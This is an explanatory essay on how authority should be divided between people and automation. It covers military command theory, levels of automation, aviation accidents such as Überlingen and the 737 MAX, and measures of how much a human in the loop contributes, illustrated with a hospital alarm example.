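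Pigeau and McCann illustrate the difference with a car factory. When workers "work to rule", they do exactly what the written procedures require, and production slows down because they no longer solve the hundreds of small problems that no rule covers. They are still able to be creative but are unwilling to be, which is why the definition of command mentions will as well as creativity.

On this account, whether someone commands or controls depends less on rank than one might expect. An officer who relays an order unchanged is only controlling. A soldier cut off from his unit is commanding when he works out how to complete the mission, even though he has nobody to give orders to. One person can also do both, as when a shooter commands by deciding when to open fire and then controls by correcting his aim. If a second person tells him when to start and stop, that person commands and the shooter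 only controls. On the ward, the nurse who answers each warning as the procedure requires is controlling. The senior nurse commands when she sees that the procedure isn't working that night and replaces it with hourly checks.

Pigeau and McCann require command to be creative, but they also count starting and stopping a procedure as acts of command, and these often take no creativity. A ward manager who orders a standard evacuation when she smells smoke makes the most important decision of the night without inventing anything. It seems better to identify command by what a person decides, and to treat creativity as something that good commanders often need.

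### Authority and responsibility out of balance

Pigeau and McCann measure a person's capacity to command along three dimensions. Competency covers physical, intellectual, emotional and interpersonal skill. Authority is partly legal, given by law and regulation, and partly personal, earned from colleagues through reputation and example. Responsibility combines a willingness to answer for the authority one holds with a sense of obligation to the mission.

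"Responsibility" here has an unusual meaning, as something a person accepts. A superior can list a subordinate's duties, but the subordinate has this kind of responsibility only after accepting them. Accountability doesn't depend on acceptance, since an inquiry can summon a manager who thinks the matter has nothing to do with her.

Setting competency aside for a moment, they combine high and low levels of the other two:

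| Authority | Responsibility accepted | Pigeau and McCann's term | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Maximal command | The senior nurse may switch off the alarm and is ready to answer for doing so. |
| Low | High | Ineffectual command | A nurse feels answerable for the patients the alarm misses, but may not change the threshold or call in more staff. |
| Low | Low | Minimal command | A trainee takes readings under supervision, and nobody expects her to answer for the night. |
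| High | Low | Dangerous command | A manager sets the threshold for every ward and refuses to discuss the patients it misses. |

They consider the maximal and minimal cases balanced. A trainee should have little authority, and her authority and responsibility should grow with her competency. A highly skilled person with too little of either gets bored, and a beginner with too much of both may be overwhelmed. They say the exact shape of this relationship is a question for research. Their example of ineffectual command is General Roméo Dallaire, who led the United Nations force in Rwanda with a strong sense of obligation but without the power to act on it. They say this position puts the commander under tremendous psychological pressure.

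They then apply the scheme to machines. Suppose the hospital lets the alarm program order a sedative by itself, because the doctors are slow to answer at night. The program now has authority but can't accept responsibility, so it falls under dangerous command. The same decision moves the senior nurse towards ineffectual command, because she has lost some of her authority but the hospital still expects her to answer for what happens to the patient.

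The nurse's half of the argument is stronger because it describes a position people are actually in and doesn't depend on any view about what machines are. But it assumes that giving the program authority takes authority away from her, which need not be so. She has given up little if she sees each order before the pharmacy fills it and has time to cancel it, but her formal right to cancel is almost useless if the drug reaches the patient within seconds.

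The half about the program fits awkwardly with Pigeau and McCann's own definitions. If only humans command, a program can't be an example of dangerous command. A circuit breaker can't be responsible for cutting off the power to a whole floor, but nobody finds this alarming, because an electrician chose when it would trip and can explain why. Under these definitions, the electrician commanded and the breaker only controls. The danger begins when people give a program so much discretion that nobody has really decided what it will do, and then act as though someone had.

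### Is it true that only humans command?

Pigeau and McCann assume that only humans can command, and they call this fundamental assumption self-evident. Their reasons are that only humans think flexibly enough to solve unexpected problems, accept responsibility for success and failure, and have the drive to turn adequate performance into outstanding performance. They don't argue for any of these at length. Their definition of command also includes the word "human", so under that definition a machine that did everything a general does would still not be commanding.

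Pigeau and McCann wanted a definition that would keep a research programme consistent, and theirs can do that, but an army can't use it to decide what to let a machine do. Its claims about flexible thinking and drive depend on what machines are like, and machines change. If a program produced a battle plan that surprised its designers and worked, a supposed lack of creativity would no longer be a good reason to deny that it commands. It would also be hard to deny this on the grounds that the program has no will of its own. Pigeau and McCann define will as "diligent purposefulness", which depends on motivation and opportunity, and they offer no test for telling a motivated system from one that merely keeps going until it reaches its objective.

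They also point out that people, directly or indirectly, invented every structure and process that armies use, and that algorithms don't set their own initial conditions. This argument is about origins. One program can already choose another's settings, but tracing the chain of programs back eventually leads to a person who wrote one. That person may have left the company ten years ago and never imagined this use. Their work helps explain what happened, but they were not in command when it happened.

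The claim about responsibility is more durable because it doesn't depend on how clever machines become. An army gives its officers the power to send people to their deaths, so it wants officers it can hold accountable for how they use that power. An organisation can also be accountable in some senses, as when a hospital pays compensation or replies to a regulator. But a hospital does these things through people, and it can lose money, staff and its licence, whereas a program has little that anyone could take away. On this reading, the premise becomes "only humans should command", which is more defensible and much closer to what Pigeau and McCann need.

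Even that version protects less than it seems to. They insist that people can also choose to act as mere extensions of a control system. An officer who approves every target a program proposes, without changing or questioning any of them, is relaying orders. Keeping him in the chain satisfies a rule requiring a human presence, but by their definition he isn't commanding, and possibly nobody is.

### Who gives the commander a mission?

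Both accounts take the mission as set by someone else. Pigeau and McCann define command by what is necessary to accomplish the mission, and they don't ask where the mission came from or whether it is any good. In a note, they call the attacks of 11 September 2001 tragic and immoral, but also perfect examples of the creative expression of human will. This is consistent with their definition, which doesn't distinguish a good mission from a terrible one, just as a thermostat's error doesn't show whether 16 or 20 degrees is the better setting.

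Builder and colleagues want every commander's concept to include what is to be accomplished, but they also want it to support the concept of the commander above, as a squad leader's supports his platoon leader's. So at Ia Drang, Moore inherited his superiors' belief that the hard part was finding the enemy, and that American training and firepower would be enough after that. Builder and colleagues consider that belief arrogant and blame it for much of what went wrong. Moore's concept could therefore support his superiors' concept perfectly and still have all of its faults.

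There is good reason to keep the right to approve a mission at the top. In a democracy, elected leaders choose the wars and generals fight them, and a theory that let generals choose their own missions would be alarming. But the battles in the study suggest that missions are often made lower down. After Guderian crossed the Meuse at Sedan, his superiors repeatedly ordered him to halt. He obtained permission for a "strong reconnaissance" and used it to keep advancing until his leading troops reached the Channel coast. MacArthur went through the proper channels, but he had argued the Joint Chiefs into the objective they approved.

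The 1991 war against Iraq is the clearest example. According to Builder and colleagues, President Bush never fully spelled out the war's strategic aims, and General Colin Powell told Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander in the field, to draft the strategic directive himself. Schwarzkopf's draft of his own orders included destroying or neutralising the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. When the fighting ended after Kuwait had been freed, part of the Guard had escaped, and critics accused him of letting the war stop too soon. Builder and colleagues put some of the blame on political leaders, who had never specified how far he should go beyond liberating Kuwait. It was unclear whether Schwarzkopf had accomplished his mission, because the people entitled to decide whether it included destroying the Guard had not done so.

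## How should authority be divided between people and automation?

Once a machine can do part of a job, someone has to decide which part to give it and whether it may act without human approval. For example, a hospital could let a ward's alarm program show a score on a screen, call a doctor or start a drug. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding who does which task. They have studied it since the 1950s, and their methods are better at dividing tasks than at determining what should happen when a person's judgment conflicts with a machine's output.

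### What people and machines do better

Discussions of this question usually start with a comparison in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), a report for the US board planning the country's future air traffic control. The report's ten psychologists thought people were better at detecting faint signals (the eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night), recognising patterns, improvising, recalling useful experience years later, and reasoning from particular cases to general principles. They thought machines were faster, stronger and more consistent at routine work, and better at calculating, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, and doing several things at once.

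The psychologists warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build, and machines have since taken over much of what the Fitts list assigned to people, yet researchers still cite it. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* acknowledges extensive criticism of the list and attributes its survival to qualities philosophers look for in a scientific theory, such as plausibility. The list is also easy to use, because a designer can look up each task and give it to the better performer. But being better at a task isn't a reason to have the final say over it, just as outperforming accountants at multiplication doesn't qualify a calculator to approve the accounts.

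The same report contains much less famous advice on monitoring. Engineers often proposed that machines control air traffic while people watched for faults. Fitts and colleagues thought this monitoring was one of the worst jobs to give a person who has to stay alert. Someone with nothing to do for hours gets bored and sometimes falls asleep, and can't take over in an emergency without having followed the traffic beforehand. The group wanted machines to monitor people instead, for example by making it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

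Many employers did the opposite. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators had a great deal of responsibility but very little to do.

Fitts and colleagues also suggested that the best-informed person should make each decision, as close as possible to the source of the information. Pilots know their altitude, their fuel and whether ice is forming on the wings, so they should make on-the-spot decisions about the flight. Controllers know about traffic over a wide area, so they should plan its flow. This rule works well unless two people, or a person and a machine, each have information the other lacks.

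### Ten levels and four functions

The list assigns each task to either a person or a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, which was harder to divide this way. A person and a computer can share control by working on the same task at the same time, or trade it by handing the whole task over. Thomas Sheridan's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised a program for unscrewing a nut with a mechanical arm. The arm would turn the nut, tug at it and, if it was still stuck, turn it again. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling the control stick.

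Sheridan and Verplank arranged the possibilities on a scale of ten levels of automation. Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019), in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations*, reproduce it in a later wording, which comes to this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
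| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

The scale measures several things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person has to consider, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person finds out afterwards. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person doesn't respond. If the ward's program tried to order a sedative while the nurse was busy with another patient, the order would not go through at level 5 because it would need her approval, but at level 6 it would go through without it.

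In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension. They divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Each function can have its own level of automation. A single number for the ward's alarm would not show that the first two functions are highly automated while a nurse does the other two herself.

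In their framework, designers try out levels of automation for each function and study how each level affects the people involved. They then consider factors such as reliability, safety and cost, and recommend the highest and lowest acceptable levels. Mackeprang and colleagues adapted the framework for software that extracts information from people's written ideas, because they wanted high quality with little human effort.

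Mackeprang and colleagues also report Sidney Dekker and David Woods's objection that such lists treat automation as substitution, as if a machine could take over one piece of human work and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose the ward's nurses used to take every patient's pulse by hand. The alarm saves them that work, but it also removes a regular reason to stand at the bedside, where they might have noticed that a patient looked grey. They also now have to judge which warnings are urgent, reattach loose sensors and recognise when the alarm is silent because it has failed.

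The experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* gives this objection some support, because nobody could have predicted its results by adding up what the people and the computer each did well. When they generated options together, they performed significantly worse than when either generated them alone. Automating the choice between options reduced the operators' workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but performance rose only slightly.

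Dekker and Woods's objection is more damaging to the 1951 list than to the 2000 framework, which instructs designers to consider the effects on people. But a designer who has divided the work into four functions may miss a task that existed only because a person did all four. Neither approach settles whether the person or the machine has final authority when they conflict.

### Should a person always have the last word?

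Charles Billings, who studied aircraft automation, gave the best-known answer in his principles of human-centred automation. He held that the human bears ultimate responsibility for safety and must therefore be in command. A machine may advise or warn, and may act when told to, but it shouldn't take control on its own.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, think this principle asks too much of people. A driver may misread a situation, or read it correctly but have no time to act. They doubt it is wise to hold someone responsible for safety just because that person had all the authority. They argue that a machine should sometimes take control without permission, and they use a probabilistic model to show when this would help.

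In their first case, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind, perhaps distracted, does nothing. A computer in the second car first judges whether the situation is dangerous. If it is, the computer checks whether the driver is braking. If the driver isn't, the computer either sounds a warning or applies the brakes itself. It can be wrong at both steps, so the model needs these probabilities:

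| Symbol | Probability that |
|---|---|
| a | the computer recognises a dangerous situation as dangerous |
| b | it notices that a driver who isn't braking isn't braking |
| r | a driver who hears the warning brakes in time |
| f | it mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one |

The chance of preventing the accident is then:

with a warning: a × b × r

with automatic braking: a × b

Since r can't be more than 1, automatic braking always does at least as well as the warning, and does better whenever some drivers fail to respond. With a = 0.98, b = 0.99 and r = 0.8, automatic braking prevents about 97% of the accidents, compared with 78% for the warning.

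The result assumes that the computer's two kinds of error are independent of each other, that the brakes and the warning work properly once triggered, and that automatic braking prevents the accident when correctly triggered. Under these assumptions, the result is almost true by definition, because the formula for a warning is the formula for braking with one more possible failure.

The comparison is harder when the situation is safe. The computer then intervenes wrongly with probability f × b, whether it warns or brakes. But a mistaken warning is a nuisance, while a mistaken emergency stop can cause the car behind to crash into this one. Inagaki and Sheridan recognise this difference but don't weigh it in their model against the accidents prevented.

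Weighing it also requires knowing how often each situation occurs and how bad each result is. Suppose that for every 1,000 dangerous moments in which a driver fails to brake, there are a million safe moments in which the driver rightly doesn't brake, and that f is one in a thousand. Automatic braking then prevents 194 more accidents than warnings do, but it replaces 990 mistaken warnings with mistaken emergency stops. Braking is better only if an accident is more than about five times as bad as the extra harm from a mistaken stop. If f is one in a hundred, that figure rises to about 51. Somebody has to decide how bad the errors are, as with the threshold on the ward.

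Waiting longer would reduce f, because the computer could gather more information before judging the situation. But it would also reduce r, because a later warning gives the driver less time to respond. An advantage of letting the computer act is that it can brake much later than it can usefully warn.

The value of r may also change as drivers get used to the system. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) reports that Japanese regulators worried drivers would stop paying attention if a car performed every safety action for them. Partly for this reason, manufacturers there had designed automatic emergency braking to reduce the damage from collisions rather than prevent them.

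Inagaki replies that such braking lasts only a few seconds, so a driver gains nothing by relying on it and would be risking his life. This is convincing for the emergency itself, but a driver who trusts the brakes might read messages for the whole journey, and so benefit from relying on them long before any emergency.

### When the machine refuses

The second case in Inagaki and Sheridan's paper reverses the order of the checks. A driver glances repeatedly at the side mirror, and the computer infers that he is about to change lanes. It then checks the next lane and detects a faster car coming up from behind. The computer can warn the driver or resist the lane change. With soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can overcome it by turning harder. With hard protection, the car does not respond to his steering for a while.

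Hard protection prevents the most accidents because soft protection, such as a warning or a stiff wheel, only works if the driver gives up the manoeuvre. But if the computer is wrong and the lane is clear, a driver with soft protection can still change lanes, while one with hard protection can't, even if he has a good reason to. Mistakes are also more likely than in the braking case, because a computer can easily detect whether someone is pressing a pedal but has to infer what a glance means.

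In earlier driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers accepted automatic braking well but didn't fully accept hard protection against a lane change, although it prevented accidents that warnings did not. The computer made no errors in these experiments, so the drivers' reluctance can't have been a reaction to its mistakes. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want.

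Aircraft manufacturers had already made this choice when deciding how to keep an aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. The Airbus A320 has hard protection. When it is working normally, its flight computers will not let the pilot bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity), however far the pilot moves the control stick. The Boeing 777 has soft protection. Its control wheel pushes back when the bank passes 35 degrees, but the pilot can overcome the resistance.

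The case for hard limits is strongest when a pilot has no time to be careful. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back, and the computers will stop the aircraft from stalling (losing lift because the wing meets the air at too steep an angle). A pilot without that protection has to judge how far to pull without stalling while climbing.

Advocates of soft limits can point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, which bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail, and landed safely. A limit of 2.5 g might have left them without enough height to recover. But Airbus-style protection might well have stopped the roll that began the dive.

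Hard limits also depend on the computer having correct information about the situation. In 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The flight computers reacted as though the aircraft were close to stalling and pushed the nose down so sharply that more than a hundred people were injured. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. This is the mistaken intervention in Inagaki and Sheridan's model, made worse because the pilot could not correct it at once. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest soft protection as a compromise, because it lets the machine take authority and the person take it back.

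### Permission to change the division

If authority can pass between people and automation, someone needs permission to transfer it. Engineers on HAVEit, a European project that built prototypes of highly automated cars and trucks, used a scheme that calls this permission "change authority" and separates it from "control authority", the permission to exercise a certain share of control.

In their diagram, a horizontal scale runs from a driver who does everything to a machine that does everything. A bar above the scale marks the divisions of control that the driver can handle, and a bar below marks those the machine can handle. Small boxes mark the driving modes the designers allow. A solid arrow means someone may switch modes, and a dashed arrow means they may only suggest a switch. The letter C marks who is supposed to be in control, and the letter R marks how responsibility is divided.

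On a clear road, both bars cover the whole scale and only the driver's arrow is solid. When the car ahead stops suddenly, the driver's bar shrinks because he can't react in time. The machine's dashed arrow becomes solid, and the machine moves the C to the fully automated end and brakes. The driver's arrow stays solid, so he may still take back control.

The scheme comes with a rule for designers, similar to the balance that Pigeau and McCann want for commanders:

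responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Each term refers to a share of the control task. A nurse should not have to answer for a threshold she isn't allowed to change, and a hospital should let only people who understand the threshold change it. In the road emergency, the designers knowingly broke their own rule by letting the driver keep the authority to override the machine even though he had lost the ability to use that authority well. They did this because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override.

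The inequality only sets upper limits, so an arrangement in which nobody is responsible for anything would satisfy it. The engineers avoid this by adding that whoever has more control should carry more responsibility, and that the people behind a machine carry the machine's share. This is sensible but puts much of the burden on designers, who have to know in advance what drivers will be able to do. Designers also have to express responsibility as a numerical share, though before an accident people usually describe it only in words.

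The scheme is more useful for the moment when control passes between driver and machine. Each may leave the steering to the other, or both may try to steer at once. The HAVEit engineers considered the first error more dangerous because nobody is controlling the car. Their machine therefore kept control until it detected clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel and pressure on a pedal. If the driver didn't respond in time, it brought the car to a safe stop.

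### Two orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Swiss air traffic controller in charge of both was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual collision warning on his radar. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call him but couldn't get through.

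Less than a minute before the collision, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later TCAS, a collision-avoidance system on board both aircraft, told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The controller, who didn't know this, repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's crew continued to follow him, and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

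Either source of orders would probably have been enough alone. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have gone up and the other down. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed level, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,000 feet below it. TCAS units coordinate their advice, but this works only if both crews follow it.

A levels-of-automation scale would not have revealed the problem. TCAS was at level 4 because it suggested one action and left the flying to the pilots. By Billings's principle, people were fully in command. But several people were involved, and the rules on whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual called following the controller's instructions the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS an additional aid, while the Boeing's crew had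 learned to follow TCAS.

The answer is clearer under the 1951 principle that the best-informed party should decide. At Überlingen, TCAS updated about once a second and received the other aircraft's altitude directly. The controller's radar was slower, and he was also handling a delayed flight on the other screen. TCAS therefore had better information in the final minute, although the controller was better placed to plan the traffic an hour earlier. But the principle only helps if everyone knows when authority passes between them, and the controller didn't know that TCAS had issued an instruction.

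Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in much the same way. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. Airbus has since equipped some aircraft with an autopilot that flies the TCAS manoeuvre itself and that a pilot can disconnect. In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, this autopilot replaces a warning with an action, and it removes most of the uncertainty about whether the crew will respond.

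### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added a program called MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS used only one sensor at a time to measure the angle, although the aircraft had two, and Boeing left the program out of the pilots' manual.

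In October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air aircraft gave a reading about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down soon after take-off from Jakarta. The captain raised it with a switch under his thumb, but after about five seconds MCAS pushed it down again. He countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who lost control. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019 a similar false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight with 157 people on board.

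MCAS is hard to place on the ten-level scale. It acted without asking or informing the crew, which puts it near the top. But the crew could interrupt it with a thumb switch, or stop it completely by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. The highest levels don't allow that much control. The scale also assumes that the person knows there is a machine to approve, veto or question.

Billings's principle was also formally satisfied, because the pilots had final authority and a pair of switches for exercising it. A different crew had used those switches on the same Lion Air aircraft the evening before and landed safely, though they had never heard of MCAS either. Boeing had assumed that any crew would recognise the fault within a few seconds as a runaway tail motor, a failure pilots already trained for. But MCAS worked in bursts while other alarms were going off, so it looked different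 from a motor that never stops. Without information they needed, the pilots were unable to use their authority to turn it off in time.

Telling pilots about MCAS did not prevent a second crash. After the first, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on what to do, and the Ethiopian crew did cut power to the tail motor. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed too hard on the tail for them to move it by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down a final time.

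Boeing later limited what MCAS could do and improved what pilots knew about it. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the aircraft reaches a steep angle, and never moves the tail further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the control column. In the braking model, the second sensor lowers f, the chance of intervening in a safe situation. The other two changes make a mistaken intervention less harmful, which the model leaves out because it treats each intervention as a single event.

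### Moving authority during operation

In both accidents, designers and rule-makers had decided before take-off who held authority, or had failed to decide. Some recent work tries to shift authority between people and automation while a system is running. For example, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) use learned models to determine when a system should change its level of automation.

*World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) applies a similar idea to warehouses and freight yards, where a central program directs autonomous vehicles. The program has an overview of the whole site, but its information about any one vehicle may be out of date. Each vehicle has less information about the site but more about what is directly in front of it. The paper proposes giving authority to whichever has the better information, much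 as Fitts and colleagues recommended for pilots and controllers.

A separate program monitors the interaction and transfers authority between the central program and the vehicle. The vehicle takes over when it comes within a set distance of its target, when its sensor readings differ from the central program's data by more than a set amount, or when that data is older than a set age. It also takes over when the target is a manual or partly automated machine whose internal state the central program can't observe well. Authority returns to the central program when the vehicle has finished. The receiving side must acknowledge each transfer, which prevents a gap in which neither is in charge. If neither has reliable information, the equipment stops and waits for clearance.

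Markaj and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two vehicles heading for the same transfer point. The central program had an old message that the point was ready, but the machinery there was still moving. With fixed authority, both vehicles acted on the old message and blocked each other after 12 seconds. With the new scheme, the first vehicle took over at 7 seconds, as it approached the point, and its sensors corrected the central program's information. The central program then held the second vehicle back, and both vehicles completed their work.

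This was one scenario, which the paper calls a qualitative demonstration, and it assumed that the program transferring authority never failed. Both parties to each transfer were also software. The crew at Überlingen had seconds to deal with two opposite orders, and a controller talking to another aircraft could not have acknowledged a transfer as quickly as a vehicle can. A scheme for people would need fewer transfers, or rules simple enough to learn beforehand, like the current rule that TCAS orders take priority over the controller's.

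Someone also has to choose the scheme's settings. Markaj and colleagues set the distance, the permitted disagreement and the maximum age of the information by hand, and regard finding good values as the main unsolved problem. A longer distance lets the vehicle decide earlier, with better information about the machine it is approaching but less information about what the other vehicles are doing. Whoever sets that distance has change authority over every later transfer, even if they are far from the site at the time.

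## How much does the person in the loop contribute to the outcome?

The Lion Air pilots had the authority to switch MCAS off, but they lacked the information they needed to do so in time. Many automated systems keep a person "in the loop", so that the machine can't act until the person approves, or "on the loop", so that the machine acts unless the person stops it. Both arrangements determine who may intervene, but not how much difference that person makes. Researchers have tried to estimate that difference with calculations and experiments.

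### The work that automation leaves behind

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, thought that automation could make the remaining human work harder. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes designers who consider operators unreliable and therefore automate as much as they can. The operators keep the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. They usually have to monitor the machinery and take over when it isn't working.

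Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while under a novice the output swings above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a novice, yet will have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

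Operators who rarely control a plant also have a poorer picture of its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to respond to a sudden failure doesn't have that time. She also worried about the next generation of operators, because the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running them manually. Similarly, nurses who worked on a ward before the alarm arrived may be good at recognising a deteriorating patient without it, while those who trained later have had less practice.

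Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Fitts and colleagues warned against giving people this job, and Bainbridge later cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee that they will pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

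If a computer makes decisions because it can consider more information than a person, and do so faster, nobody can check its decisions as fast as it makes them. A supervisor can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to supervise the computer if the employer installed it because that judgement wasn't good enough.

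Her remedies all have drawbacks. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Designers could make automatic systems fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until operators can no longer control it. They could also make a computer use decision methods that its operator can follow, and work at a pace the operator can keep up with, even if other methods are more efficient. The best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

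Bainbridge argues briefly from other people's studies and doesn't estimate how much skill an operator loses. The argument doesn't imply that operators contribute little, because someone who rescues a plant once in ten years may contribute more in that hour than in the rest of the decade.

### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer propose a way to put a number on a person's contribution. Imagine someone who sees only the machine's output and tries to predict the final action. If the predictions are always right, the person in the loop has added nothing of their own. The score is:

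Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the final action and Y is the machine's output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an action that happens with probability p, it is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the action once the machine's output is known. The score is the share of the original uncertainty about the action that remains. It is 0 if the output completely determines the action, and 1 if the action is independent of the output. Douer and Meyer treat the score as a measure of causal responsibility, and their general version includes everything the machine measures, infers and selects.

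On the ward, a threshold of 7 produced warnings for 160 of every 1,000 patients, or 16%. Let the action be calling a doctor. Suppose a nurse follows the alarm 99% of the time, meaning that she calls a doctor after 99% of warnings and also for 1% of the patients about whom the alarm stays silent. She then calls a doctor for this share of all patients:

0.16 × 0.99 + 0.84 × 0.01 = 0.1668

An action with that probability has an entropy of 0.650 bits. Once we know whether the alarm sounded, the remaining entropy is that of a 1% event, or 0.081 bits. Her score is 0.081 / 0.650, or about 0.12.

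The same steps give the scores of other nurses:

| Calls a doctor after a warning | Calls a doctor after silence | Uncertainty once the alarm is known (bits) | Total uncertainty (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.081 | 0.650 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.469 | 0.775 | 0.61 |
| 99% | Never | 0.013 | 0.630 | 0.02 |
| 90% | Never | 0.075 | 0.595 | 0.13 |
| 50% (tosses a coin) | 50% (tosses a coin) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

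The score depends heavily on what "following the alarm 90% of the time" means. A nurse who ignores a tenth of the warnings but never acts without one scores only 0.13. To score 0.61, she must also call a doctor for 84 of the 840 patients for whom the alarm doesn't sound.

### Why the final word can count for little

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to their target-sorting weapon. A human operator decides whether to engage each object and can overrule the machine either way. The operator's choice completely determines what happens, yet their score can be close to 0.

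A sensible operator takes the machine's classification into account. An object the machine classifies as a target is more likely to be one, so the operator needs less evidence of their own to engage it than if the machine had classified it as a non-target. The better the machine is compared with the operator, the less often the operator's own evidence will outweigh its output. If the machine is much better, someone who knew only its output could predict almost every decision, even though the operator was free to decide otherwise.

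To calculate scores, they assume that the operator and the machine observe different properties of an object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signal, and that their errors are unrelated. They also assume that both weigh the possible errors in the same way, and that the operator knows how accurate the machine is and always chooses the action with the best expected result. In the main example, a fifth of the objects are targets, and engaging a non-target is two-thirds as bad as missing a target.

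The results depend mainly on sensitivity, the d′ of the alarm's threshold formula, which measures how well someone or something can tell the two kinds of object apart:

| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's score |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 1 |
| Equal, and both low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Equal, and both high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| More than double | Below 0.2 |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

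The score rises if the operator and the machine's designers weigh errors differently. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the score is below 0.1 if both weigh errors alike, and between 0.4 and 0.5 if their criteria for acting differ by a factor of more than ten. The operator then relies less on the machine, even though it is very accurate, because its threshold suits the designers' priorities.

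This model leaves out time, so it gives an operator in the loop the same score as one on the loop. In practice, the difference between them can be large if the operator is too busy to respond.

The same method can show what a nurse adds to the ward's alarm, which has a sensitivity of 2. Without her, the alarm makes 112 errors per 1,000 patients if misses and needless warnings count equally. After a warning, the odds that the patient is deteriorating are about 3.4 to 1. When there is no warning, they are about 10 to 1 against. Suppose the nurse also looks at every patient, and her own judgement has a sensitivity of 2 and errors unrelated to the alarm's. If she combines her judgement with the alarm perfectly, she calls a doctor for about 81% of patients with a warning and 5% of those without. Her score is 0.55, and the errors fall to 74 per 1,000 patients.

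If her sensitivity is 1, she calls a doctor after about 92% of warnings and hardly ever when there is no warning. Her score drops to 0.18, and the ward makes 108 errors, almost as many as with no nurse. So if the loss of practice that worried Bainbridge halved a nurse's skill, the ward would lose most of the benefit of having her check the alarm, even though her authority would be the same.

### What the score misses

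In these calculations, a higher score goes with fewer errors only because the nurse is assumed to use her information perfectly. Without that assumption, the score measures how often a person departs from the machine's output, not whether they were right to do so.

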